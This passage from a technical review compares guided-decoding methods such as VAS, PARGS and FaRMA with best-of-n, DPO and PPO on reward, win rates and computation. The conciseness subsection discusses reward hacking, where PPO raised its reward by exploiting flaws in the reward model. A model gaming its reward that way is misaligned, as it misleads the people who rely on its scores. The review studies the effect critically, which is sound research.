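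Quamar and colleagues also found that schedules starting with many candidates per block and then reducing the number did better than an even split, which in turn did better than starting with few. In their example, four blocks use either 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates or 3 each. Both schedules total 12 candidates, but the uneven one has a slightly lower KL bound, 1.58 instead of 1.73. A blockwise decoder with an even split, like the one in the Google study, may therefore perform somewhat worse than it could.

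### Changing the rewards or the base model

To test whether users can rebalance the rewards without retraining, Mudgal and colleagues gave CD-FUDGE two outputs, one for length and one for helpfulness and harmlessness, and ranked blocks by a weighted sum of the two. Giving length more weight made the replies longer and lowered their win rate. The drop is mild evidence that the judge does not simply score longer replies higher.

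In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) avoid having to choose the weights by recalculating them at every block, with the most weight on whichever objective is doing worst. They trained their value functions with the CD-FUDGE loss and used them to choose among several sampled blocks at each step. Their method achieved higher worst-case rewards and win rates than the methods they compared it with, and also did better when judged by a language model. So a second team got good results from blockwise selection with the CD-FUDGE loss, although that loss had done badly on the length task in the Google study.

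Replacing the base model is a harder test, because V predicts what one particular model will write next. Mudgal and colleagues used the CD-Q value function they had trained for PaLM 2-XXS, unchanged, to select blocks from the larger PaLM 2-XS. It performed about as well as best-of-n. That is a better result than on the model it was trained for, though the difference may just be noise in the win rates. The two models come from the same family and presumably continue a given text in similar ways, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a value function would work with another company's model.

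### Starting from a DPO model

Guided decoding can also be combined with retraining. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise best-of-n to four DPO models with different KL values, using the CD-Q value function trained on the original base model. At a win rate of about 70%, the combination needed as few as four candidates per block, whereas blockwise best-of-n on the original base model needed 32. The combination's reward-KL curve was about the same as that of blockwise best-of-n alone, so the gain was in computation, with a single DPO training run reducing the samples needed for every later answer.

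The KL values for the combination are doubtful, however. Mudgal and colleagues added the DPO model's KL to the bound for blockwise best-of-n, and this sum can be too low. Suppose that DPO shifts the probabilities exactly as best-of-4 would. Taking the best of four answers from that DPO model is then the same as best-of-16, which has a KL of 1.84, but adding two best-of-4 values gives only 1.27. The sum is too low because selection favours the answers that DPO had already made more likely. The combination may therefore have a higher KL than the plot shows. The reduction in samples does not depend on this calculation.

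More recent models show a similar benefit. Two of the models in Quamar and colleagues' test were versions of Llama-3.1-8B from the Tülu 3 project, one fine-tuned on example answers and the other trained further with DPO. On the Anthropic prompts, blockwise selection beat the ordinary answers of the fine-tuned version 76.8% of the time and those of the DPO version 73.2% of the time. The win rate of best-of-30 fell more, from 69.3% against the fine-tuned version to 61.7% against the DPO version. Preference training had left both methods less room to improve the answers.

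### The fixed-throughput test

In the main experiments, a DPO model wrote one answer while blockwise best-of-n sampled several continuations for every block. To equalize the number of samples, Mudgal and colleagues returned to the length task and compared blockwise best-of-n using four candidates per block with the best of four DPO answers. Blockwise best-of-n still gave longer answers at the same KL.

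The correction addresses a fair objection, but it matches the methods only on the number of tokens generated. Blockwise best-of-n also ran the value function V on all four candidates, which roughly doubled its computation, while picking the longest of four finished answers takes almost none. With the same computation, DPO could have used best-of-8. The choice of task matters more. Blockwise best-of-n did best on length, where V was accurate and the result was level with best-of-n. On helpfulness, it fell behind best-of-n from the plain base model, so DPO with best-of-4 would quite possibly have won there.

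### Whether the KL axis favours the retrained models

Mudgal and colleagues say that their KL measure favours PPO, DPO and IPO. The plots use the KL of whole answers, and these three methods retrain the model to optimise the trade-off between reward and that same quantity. Tokenwise guidance instead solves a separate optimisation problem at each token.

The mismatch is in the reward, because V assumes that the base model will write the rest of the answer. The divergence is consistent, since the KL values of the individual tokens add up to the KL of the whole answer. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two branches. The first always leads to a reward of 0.1. In the second, the base model gets a reward of 1 only 5% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. As λ increases, tokenwise guidance settles on the first branch and gets a reward of 0.1, although it could have steered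 to the reward of 1 in the second.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. In the two-token example, guidance with a perfect value function still got about 95% of the possible gain. Zhou and colleagues measured a larger effect with Llama 3 8B as the base model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Guidance by average reward solved 77.8% of the problems at a KL of 6.39, while their method solved 78.4% at a KL of 2.65. Their method also uses a different loss and different training data, so the wrong objective accounts for only part of the difference.

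The remark makes the length result more convincing, because tokenwise guidance beat PPO, DPO and IPO on a measure that favored them. It does not explain the helpfulness result well, and the inaccurate value functions are a simpler explanation. It also shows how far the retrained models were from the optimum of their own objective, since an ideal solution would have had the highest average reward at every KL divergence.

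The upper bounds overstate the KL of best-of-n and blockwise best-of-n, so using their true KL would not remove their lead over the retrained models at equal KL. The ranking of the two methods is less certain, and measuring the true KL of both could shrink the gap between them on helpfulness and summarisation.

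## Learned value functions against Best-of-128 and PPO

In the Controlled Decoding experiments, guiding the base model one token at a time did little better than PPO and DPO on helpfulness. Han and colleagues reported much better results with Value Augmented Sampling (VAS), a similar method they developed independently. With GPT-4 as the judge, VAS beat PPO and DPO and roughly matched best-of-128.

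### How Value Augmented Sampling works

A frozen base model generates tens of thousands of answers, a reward model scores them, and a separate value function learns from the scores. Its training target combines the actual score, as in CD-FUDGE, with the value function's predictions later in the answer, as in CD-Q.

During generation, the value function V scores the k most probable next tokens, usually 20, and the decoder multiplies each one's probability by exp(λV). Tokens outside the top k remain possible, and the decoder treats each of them as if it had the average value of the k candidates. It uses the average because the zero point of V is arbitrary. If all 20 candidates had values near −2 and λ were 1, guidance would multiply their probabilities by about 0.14, and a token outside the top 20 that was left unadjusted would become about seven times as likely relative to them. Results got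 considerably worse when Han and colleagues removed the average.

At a guidance weight of 5, scoring 10 or 20 candidates (k) worked better than scoring 100 or 200, perhaps because a small k keeps the text closer to what the base model would write.

VAS may have done better than the one-pass guidance in Controlled Decoding because it scores each candidate separately, which beat a one-pass design in Han and colleagues' own tests. This is only a guess, because the two papers also used different models, data and judges.

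Han and colleagues present their rule as the exact solution to maximising reward under a KL limit, but Zhou and colleagues later showed that it is not. Using the average reward does let a user combine value functions with any weights at decoding time, because the value function for a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the separate value functions. The exact value is the logarithm of an average exponential and does not split this way. When Han and colleagues optimised three qualities of a summary together, VAS raised all three rewards. PPO, trained on the sum of the three rewards, kept switching between them, and one had collapsed by the end of training.

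### GPT-4's verdicts on summaries

The main comparison used SEAHORSE, a dataset of 96,000 texts with summaries and human ratings. Han and colleagues trained reward models of 780 million parameters for three qualities: attribution (whether the article supports everything in the summary), coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. The base model was a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, and the value function was the same size. GPT-4 had to choose one of two summaries, so there were no ties. The table shows how often it chose the VAS summary.

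| Opponent | Average | Attribution | Main ideas | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.0% | 73.1% | 77.0% | 74.9% |
| PPO | 60.1% | 64.8% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0% | 62.2% | 54.7% | 54.0% |
| FUDGE | 59.7% | 59.2% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
| Best-of-128 | 49.1% | 49.7% | 48.3% | 49.2% |

As in the original FUDGE, the baseline is a classifier trained on unfinished summaries from the dataset and their human labels. Its training didn't use the reward models or the base model's own summaries, so the 59.7% reflects a difference in training data as well as in method.

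Guided decoding effectively tied with best-of-128. Even with 1,000 comparisons, the standard error would be 1.6 points. Best-of-128 used at least six times as much computation as guided decoding and took about 4.4 times as long on one GPU.

However, Han and colleagues made this comparison only at n = 128, and a much smaller n might have done about as well. Judged by the reward model that ranks the summaries, best-of-128 should beat a single base-model summary up to 99% of the time. GPT-4's choices imply a win rate of only about 76%, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula from VAS's 75.0% win rate against the base model and 50.9% loss rate against best-of-128. Since the reward model and GPT-4 agree so loosely, most of the 128 samples may have done little to raise the win rate under GPT-4.

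### Higher reward and lower win rate on conciseness

On conciseness, PPO reached a higher reward than VAS but a significantly lower win rate against the base model. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that PPO raised the score by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

The judge's instructions suggest another possible cause. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict which summary a cultivated reader with strict views on grammar would prefer, not which was more concise. A very short summary could deserve its conciseness score and still lose because it was dull or left out something interesting. The experiment can't show whether the model exploited errors in its reward or optimized for too narrow a goal.

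Both problems get worse with stronger optimisation, and Han and colleagues picked the PPO run and checkpoint with the highest reward, so a more weakly optimised PPO model might have won more often. But they also chose the guidance weight for VAS by highest reward, so the selection did not obviously favour either method.

### Dialogue, and the accuracy of the value function

For dialogue, Han and colleagues used LLaMA-2 7B, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, and a public reward model. VAS won 55% of comparisons with DPO and did about as well as best-of-128. They chose the DPO checkpoint with the best win rate against the base model but tuned VAS only for reward, which gave DPO one advantage. But DPO learned from the dataset's fixed pairs and VAS from the reward model, so the 55% does not isolate the effect of guidance.

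VAS also did better than DPO on other tasks. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on varied subjects, the base model scored 3.38, DPO 3.91 and VAS 4.29. Han and colleagues then gave four-option multiple-choice medical questions to DPO and VAS models that had equal win rates on dialogue. Accuracy fell from 33.8% for the base model to 31.1% with VAS and 25.9% with DPO, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

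To see how much the value function's accuracy matters, the researchers trained it on different amounts of data. They measured its error on half-finished answers by comparing its predictions with the average reward of ten sampled completions.

| Training answers | Mean squared error | Reward of guided answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

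More accurate value functions led to higher rewards. The reference values are noisy, so even a perfect value function would show some error. The rewards come from the same reward model that was used to train the value function, and the experiment does not show whether GPT-4 would also have preferred the higher-reward answers.

A smaller value function was less effective but still useful. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model guiding LLaMA-2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the guided answers to the base model's 68% of the time. At k = 20, using the smaller value function reduces computation per token from about 21 times the base model's to about four times. Pythia is also an older and weaker model family than LLaMA-2, so size may not explain all of the loss in quality.

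### Teaching GPT-3.5 to use a tool

Han and colleagues also tested VAS on GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI does not release. The task was to turn a user's request into a sequence of calls to a home-search tool. They collected GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 requests, labelled each one a success or a failure, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia value function on the labels. At each step, OpenAI's API returned the five most probable tokens, and the value function adjusted the choice among them.

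With one worked example in the prompt, guidance raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5%, eliminating more than half of the failures. Without an example, it rose only from 17.4% to 27.9%. Guidance restricted to five tokens can't do much when GPT-3.5 rarely gives the right call much probability. A success label is a much more reliable reward than a model of human preferences, so this gain doesn't suggest similar gains in chat. The experiment included no reranking or fine-tuning baseline, so it does not show that guidance was the best way to improve GPT-3.5.

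### Does joint training explain PPO's weakness?

Han and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to learning a policy (the language model being trained) and a value function together. The value function has to predict the rewards of a policy that keeps changing, and its errors distort the policy's next update. They add that the KL limit makes the optimisation even harder. VAS avoids this circularity because its base model never changes.

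Their main evidence is that PPO stayed unstable on the dialogue task after they tried three codebases and more than 20 combinations of settings. But Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, successfully trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on the same dataset. On a held-out scorer, the base model got 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons with DPO, preferred DPO's in 30% and called 28% ties. Counting ties as half, PPO's win rate was 56%, about the same as VAS's against a different DPO model.

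Xu, Fu and colleagues recommend larger batches, rescaling the advantages (how much better each token did than expected), and slowly updating the reference model used for the KL penalty. These changes helped a lot in code generation but little in dialogue, where their basic version of PPO already scored 0.706. So neither the dataset nor the model size made PPO fail. Han and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters (small matrices added to fixed weights), which may have contributed to the failure, but they did not test this. The conciseness result also counts against their explanation that PPO got stuck at a low reward, because PPO beat VAS on reward there.

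There is better evidence that PPO's value functions are inaccurate. *VinePPO* (2024) replaces them with direct estimates, made by sampling several continuations from a point in the answer and averaging their rewards. *TPPO* (2026) tests how often a standard PPO value function correctly predicts whether the expected reward rises or falls between two points in an answer. It was right 50.5% to 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance, and a redesigned version reached only 52.7% to 53.9%.

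None of this shows that joint training causes the inaccuracy. The value functions in Controlled Decoding learned from a frozen model and were inaccurate too. A changing policy also does not always make a value function obsolete. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen value function supplied the reward for training on mathematics, and its ability to rank answers by correctness did not decline significantly over 310 training steps. However, that result is for finished answers, and PPO needs values for unfinished ones.

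### Searching with PPO's own value function

A PPO value function can be useful even if it is inaccurate. PPO training produces one as a by-product, and most developers then discard it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used it to guide the PPO model's output. Their method, PPO-MCTS, chooses each token by Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to choose moves.

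Before each token, the search runs a fixed number of simulations. A simulation starts from the current text and moves down a tree of possible continuations, at each step taking the token with the highest

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + N′)

Q is the estimated reward after that token, net of KL penalties, and p is the PPO model's probability for it. N is the number of earlier visits to the current text, N′ is the number of visits to the text with the new token added, and c is a constant. The second term favours likely tokens that the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches unexplored text, it scores the text with the value function and updates the averages along the path. After the simulations, the decoder chooses the next token according to how often they visited each option.

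The most detailed experiment used GPT-2 Large, a small model even then, to continue negative texts in a positive tone for up to 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Lower perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model indicates more natural text.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 100 training steps | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| The same, best-of-50 ranked by the value function | 51.5% | 3.56 |
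| The same, best-of-50 ranked by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| The same, sampling by value alone | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| The same, tree search with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| The same, tree search with the value function (PPO-MCTS) | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO, 500 training steps | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| PPO, 1,000 training steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |

In their main results, Liu, Cohen and colleagues ranked the best-of-n candidates with the value function and report little or no improvement. Ranking with the reward model, the usual method, raised the success rate by 20 points. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) also found that PPO's value function was worse at reranking mathematics solutions than a verifier trained alongside the language model. Tree search may tolerate the value function's errors better than reranking does, because it averages many scores and also uses the PPO model's probabilities.

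Even 72.2% is surprisingly low, because if every sample had a 52% chance of being positive, at least one of 50 samples would almost certainly be positive. Either the PPO model nearly always failed on some prompts, or the score used for ranking did not match the final test.

Longer training achieved nearly as much as search but made the text somewhat less fluent. It adds no computation to each answer, whereas search with 50 simulations per token makes generation up to 100 times slower, before any speedup from reusing parts of the tree. The two approaches also work together, with search on the 500-step model reaching 96.2%. Human judges found the search output more positive than ordinary PPO's in 49% of comparisons and less positive in 27%.

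The benefit was much smaller in chat. With LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's data, PPO-MCTS raised the average reward from 1.718 to 1.753, a difference equivalent to a preference of just 51% under the Bradley-Terry formula. Its win rate with human judges was 5 points higher than PPO's. These gains are small given that generation could be up to 40 times slower.

Sampling by value alone, without search, lowered the chat reward to 0.895. This is compatible with the good results of VAS because the baseline sampled from the top k tokens according to their values, without weighting them by their probabilities under the PPO model. VAS multiplies the values by those probabilities, so a small error in the values can't easily promote an unlikely token.

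In Han and colleagues' summary comparisons, VAS beat PPO-MCTS 57.0% of the time. They gave PPO-MCTS 11 simulations per token to match the computation of VAS. A larger search might have closed some of the gap, since raising the number of simulations from 10 to 50 in the sentiment experiment increased the success rate from 79.0% to 86.7%.

### Retraining the value function on guided answers

The value function in VAS, like those in Controlled Decoding, learns only from unguided text. *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training its value function in rounds, first on four base-model answers to each prompt and then on answers from the guided model.

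The second round makes the predictions more realistic, because guidance will also influence the rest of the answer, but they are still not exact. In the earlier two-token example, the correct value for a first token of A was 0.823. A value function trained only on guided answers would learn 1.30, because it ignores the KL penalty for the second token, and the decoder would start with A 57% of the time instead of the ideal 46%. The original version started with A 35% of the time, about as far below the ideal.

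The experiment on Anthropic's dialogue data used a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as the base model, with a reward model and a value function of 1 billion parameters each. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the base model's on 300 prompts and had to pick a winner. DPO and IPO were online versions that learned from the same reward model. FUDGE here means a value function trained on the base model's answers.

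| Method | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|
| Iterative value function | 77.5% |
| Online DPO | 72.5% |
| VAS | 68.5% |
| Online IPO | 66.6% |
| FUDGE | 64.9% |

The 9-point lead over VAS is fairly convincing, but the 5-point lead over DPO is not, since the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points if the two results are independent. VAS did worse than DPO here, whereas Han and colleagues found that it did slightly better. Their experiment favoured VAS because the value function was as large as the base model and DPO did not learn from the reward model. Liu, Li and colleagues did not test PPO or best-of-n, so their results don't show whether retraining would have made VAS outperform best-of-128.

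Some of the gain came from the extra samples and some from the second round. When the value function was used to select whole blocks of text in a beam search, the average dialogue reward was about 2.7 for VAS, 2.8 after one round of the new method and 3.1 after two. A third round added only 0.05. For summaries, the second round raised the reward from 4.25 to 4.3, so the benefit of retraining varies by task.

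Liu, Li and colleagues also plot reward against KL, and their method leads on both tasks. On dialogue it reached a reward of 1.75 at a KL of 0.3, while DPO levelled off at 1.65. They describe the KL as token-level. If this means an average per token, 0.3 is equivalent to a KL of 30 over a 100-token answer, three times the limit that Mudgal and colleagues set to avoid overfitting.

Applying the value function at every fourth token instead of every token gave similar dialogue rewards at the same KL and made generation 4.4 times faster. For summaries, Liu, Li and colleagues applied it at every second token, the longest interval that did not reduce quality.

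## Partial-text reward models against best-of-10, DPO and PPO

The value functions of Mudgal and colleagues and of Han and colleagues learn from answers that the base model has to write first. A partial-text reward model instead learns from existing human preference data, with both answers in each pair cut to the same length. Rashid and colleagues used such a model to build a guided decoder called PARGS (partial alignment as reward-guided sampling). They compared it with best-of-10 and DPO on three tasks and with PPO on one. PARGS roughly matched best-of-10 and PPO at summarising Reddit posts, but in dialogue its gain in reward was only a third of best-of-10's.

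### Training on unfinished answers

Rashid and colleagues proved that an ordinary reward model can give unfinished answers any score, then tested whether its scores for unfinished answers are unreliable in practice. They took 40 pairs of summaries, left ten pairs complete, and cut ten pairs each to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. Two people judged which summary in each pair looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs but on only 43% to 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than chance. This is only weak support for the theory, because there were just ten pairs at each length, and fewer after removing ties.

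PARGS starts from an existing reward model and trains it for one more epoch on fragments of answers, on the assumption that the preferred answer also has the better fragment. For summaries, Rashid and colleagues sampled twice as many fragment pairs as complete pairs, which gave a reward of 2.36. Sampling equal numbers lowered the reward to 1.64, and sampling three times as many fragment pairs brought no further gain.

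Rashid's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (2026), adds a test of the assumption about fragments. The base model wrote three completions from the first 25% or 50% of each rejected summary, and a reward model compared them with the preferred summary. The preferred summary beat all three completions 62% of the time at the 25% cut and 60% at the 50% cut. If all four texts were equally good, it would do so 25% of the time. But the preferred summary was never cut, so it may have won because the base model writes poor endings. If poor openings were the cause, the figure should have risen when more of the rejected summary was kept, but it did not.

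*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) proposes a more cautious approach of checking the fragment pairs with a second reward model and dropping or down-weighting the unreliable ones during training.

### Rewards on three tasks

For summaries, the base model was a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, and the scorer was a DeBERTa model a little under half its size. For dialogue, a DeBERTa scorer guided Llama-2-7b, which is about 20 times larger. For UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions, the base model was Zephyr-7B and the scorer had 1.3 billion parameters. PARGS used ten candidates per token. The table gives average rewards and standard errors over 100 prompts. A complete-answer reward model that did not guide PARGS assigned these rewards.

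| Method | TL;DR summaries | HH dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, top-k sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled Decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −1.08 ± 0.21 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.2 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
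| DPO | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.79 ± 0.31 | −0.57 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 | not tested | not tested |

Rewards are not comparable across tasks, so PARGS's improvement over the base model is given here as a percentage of best-of-10's. It was 107% on summaries, 34% in dialogue and 29% on UltraFeedback.

Comparing the greedy version of PARGS with ARGS best isolates the effect of training on partial text, because both methods pick tokens greedily. This training improved summaries, made no difference in dialogue and may have helped slightly on UltraFeedback.

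The reward comparison may favour best-of-10. Rashid and colleagues write that best-of-10 returns the best answer "according to the reward model", which may well be the model that also computed the average rewards. If so, best-of-10 chose its answers using the same model that evaluated them, whereas PARGS did not. The GPT-4 evaluation doesn't have this problem. The next table gives the percentages of prompts on which PARGS won, tied and lost in that evaluation.

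| Opponent | TL;DR summaries | HH dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 73 / 0 / 27 | 49 / 11 / 40 | 42 / 23 / 35 |
| Best-of-10 | 55 / 0 / 45 | 36 / 11 / 53 | 29 / 19 / 52 |
| DPO | 59 / 1 / 40 | 27 / 14 / 59 | 65 / 7 / 28 |
| PPO | 56 / 0 / 44 | not tested | not tested |

If GPT-4 judged the same 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points. On summaries, PARGS's results against best-of-10 and PPO are then compatible with a draw, while best-of-10's leads on the other two tasks are probably real. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred DPO to PARGS by more than two to one, although their rewards were nearly equal. PARGS's win over DPO on UltraFeedback is weak evidence in its favor, because that DPO model scored below its own base model.

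Six people also compared PARGS's answers to UltraFeedback prompts with those of DPO and ARGS, but made only 20 comparisons for each. PARGS won 12, tied 5 and lost 3 against DPO, and won 9, tied 10 and lost 1 against ARGS. They did not judge best-of-10 answers.

### The significance tests

Rashid and colleagues compared rewards using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two methods on each prompt, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. They evidently used a one-sided test, in which a small p-value favours PARGS and a value near 1 favours the other method.

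| Opponent | TL;DR summaries | HH dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| ARGS | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.008 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| DPO | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

On summaries, PARGS scored significantly higher than best-of-10, although their averages differ by only 0.16. This could happen if PARGS won narrowly on most prompts and lost heavily on a few. According to the appendix, PARGS was significantly better than every baseline on this task, but the appendix gives no p-value for PPO, and the main text excludes PPO from this claim.

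In dialogue, PARGS was significantly better than unguided sampling, but the test gives no evidence that it beat best-of-10, DPO or even ARGS. The p-values for best-of-10 and DPO look odd, because best-of-10's lead in average reward is about four times its standard error and DPO's is well within the noise. The p-values would fit the averages better if they were swapped, but swapping them would not change this conclusion.

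The summary results also depend heavily on the guidance weight. In a separate test with ten candidates, the reward was −0.02 at a weight of 0.5, 3.88 at 1.5 and 2.65 at 2.5. The main result of 2.36 appears to use the same 1.5 setting, and the paper does not explain why the reward was 1.5 points higher in this test. That difference is larger than the gap between PARGS and ARGS, so comparing rewards across the paper's tables is unreliable.

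### What PARGS costs

Rashid and colleagues estimate that guidance adds 4.3 times the base model's computation on summaries and 0.47 times in dialogue, while best-of-10 adds 9 times. The estimate assumes that the scorer uses a cache and processes only one new token per candidate. DeBERTa processes text in both directions, so it can't use an ordinary cache and has to reprocess the whole text for every candidate. For an 80-token dialogue answer, this raises the total from about 1.5 to 20 times the base model's computation, not counting the prompt. PARGS would then use about twice as much computation as best-of-10 and still get a lower reward.

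### Why summaries and dialogue disagree

Rashid and colleagues did not test the cause. Their experiments on the number of fragments, the guidance weight and the number of candidates all use summaries, and the three main tasks differ in base model, scorer, answer length and data. They note that the dialogue scorer was 20 times smaller than the base model. Best-of-10 did well on dialogue, apparently with a similarly small reward model, so a small scorer may be adequate for complete answers but too weak for fragments.

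Longer answers could also make fragments harder to judge. *TreeBoN* (2024) found that, for answers longer than 128 tokens, an ordinary reward model's scores after a third of the answer had little correlation with its scores for the whole. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, had found a strong correlation when they cut the text where the base model's next-token prediction becomes uncertain, which tends to be where a new idea begins. *TreeBoN* attributes the difference to length. Both results concern reward models trained on complete answers, so they don't show how far PARGS overcomes the difficulty of judging early.

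The best clue comes from the follow-up, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (ICML 2025), which retested PARGS with different base models and, on both summaries and dialogue, a scorer as large as the base model. PARGS achieved 54% of PPO's gain in reward on summaries, down from 98% in the original experiment, and 61% in dialogue. The difference between the tasks nearly disappeared, and PARGS no longer matched PPO on summaries. The task is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the original result. Something specific to GPT-2 Large or its scorer probably helped PARGS. These percentages are rough, however, because the standard errors are near 0.2.

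### Scoring every next token in one pass

The follow-up's main contribution is FaRMA (faster reward model for alignment), which scores every possible next token in one pass. FaRMA also addresses a flaw in how PARGS learns. Suppose three answers in the data begin with the same fragment. One is the best answer to the prompt and beats a rival answer, while the other two lose to that rival. PARGS then learns that the shared fragment has only a one-in-three chance of being better than the rival's fragment, although it can lead to the best answer.

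FaRMA instead tries to give each fragment the reward of its best possible completion. Training alternates between two losses. One is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers. The other pushes the value of a fragment towards the highest value among its one-token extensions:

V(text so far) → max over z of V(text so far, z)

Applying this rule at every position carries the reward of the best ending back to the start of the answer. Finding the maximum takes one pass because the model outputs a score for every token. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, FaRMA never scores a fragment of the best answer below any other fragment.

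The paper also criticises value functions that predict the average reward. In its example, one fragment leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Averaging gives 0 and 4, so it favours the second fragment, while FaRMA's rule gives 6 and 4. But neither rule is right at every steering strength. The exact rule, which averages exp(r/β), gives the first fragment a value of 5.3 at β = 1 (strong steering) and 1.7 at β = 10 (weak steering), so that fragment beats the second one's 4 only when steering is strong. FaRMA's rule also ignores how unlikely the best completion is, which matters because almost any opening could in principle lead to a good answer.

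### FaRMA against DPO and PPO

The summarisation experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 100 prompts, and the dialogue experiment used a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 50 prompts. A separate reward model measured the results. The times are for generating all the answers.

| Method | TL;DR reward | TL;DR minutes | HH reward | HH minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 2 |
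| PARGS | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 | 1.63 ± 0.17 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 | 1.80 ± 0.18 | 5 |
| CARDS | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 17 | 1.92 ± 0.19 | 20 |
| DPO | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.73 ± 0.17 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 2 | 1.92 ± 0.22 | 2 |

FaRMA, DPO and PPO were statistically indistinguishable on both tasks. FaRMA took two and a half times as long as DPO and PPO to generate the answers, but only a sixth as long as PARGS. For each summary, PARGS called its scorer about 584 times and FaRMA about 53 times. DPO had trailed PPO by 1.6 points in the PARGS experiment but matched it in this one, which suggests that the earlier DPO baseline was weak.

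Smaller scorers were faster but less effective. In dialogue, the gain over the base model fell from 0.62 with the 2.8-billion-parameter scorer to 0.38 with 1 billion parameters and 0.31 with 400 million. The smallest scorer took no longer than the base model alone, to the nearest minute. This is the closest either paper comes to directly testing scorer size. It supports the idea that a small scorer limited PARGS's performance in dialogue, although the differences are within the margin of error.

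Training FaRMA for summaries took 82 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with 254 for DPO and 238 for PPO. It also used a little over a quarter of the memory. But FaRMA takes about 1.8 seconds longer to generate each summary. If the generation times were measured on similar hardware, DPO makes up its longer training time after about 5,700 summaries and PPO after about 5,200.

On UltraFeedback, with 50 prompts, PARGS had the highest reward at −1.01, followed by FaRMA at −1.20 and DPO at −1.22. The standard errors are between 0.21 and 0.29, so the order could easily be due to chance.

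### No direct comparison with best-of-n

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* reports no scores for best-of-n, on the grounds that CARDS, Li and colleagues' decoder, had already achieved higher rewards than best-of-n with less computation. CARDS generates a short segment, scores the text so far with an ordinary reward model, and either keeps the segment or tries again. The acceptance threshold rises as the answer gets longer, towards a target reward that the user sets.

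CARDS is a poor substitute here because the experimenters set its target to DPO's average reward, which limited its search. With a target of 8.5 on summaries, its reward rose from 1.73 to 2.60, well above FaRMA, DPO and PPO, but generation took 78 minutes. In dialogue, a target of 4.25 gave a reward of 2.81 in 50 minutes. Selecting among samples could therefore reach higher rewards than FaRMA did, but with long generation times.

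A rough calculation suggests that best-of-n would need between two and five samples to match FaRMA on summaries. The base model's standard error of 0.18 over 100 prompts implies a standard deviation of 1.8, and the estimate assumes that rewards are roughly normal and that differences between answers to the same prompt account for between a quarter and all of the variance. Best-of-5 would use five times as much computation as FaRMA, but a GPU could generate the five answers in parallel and might finish sooner. A measured best-of-n result would have been most useful in this range of two to five samples.

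The published examples are another reason for caution about the rewards. When asked for a guide to being morally good, CARDS gave a response that began with a question and then became an abstract about an HIV protein, yet CARDS and PPO tied for the highest average reward in dialogue. FaRMA recommended a book it attributed to the philosopher John Rawls, who never wrote it.

### Results from 2026

In his thesis, Rashid applies FaRMA to mathematics, where answers can be marked right or wrong without relying on a reward model's scores. The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and both DPO and FaRMA learned from the same pairs of solutions. FaRMA solved 68.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 55.1% for DPO and 43.4% for the base model. On the harder MATH-500 set, the figures were 43.4%, 36.8% and 29.4%. These gaps are far larger than the standard errors, which are below one percentage point. The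 experiment had no best-of-n, voting or PPO baseline, so it shows an advantage over only one DPO model.

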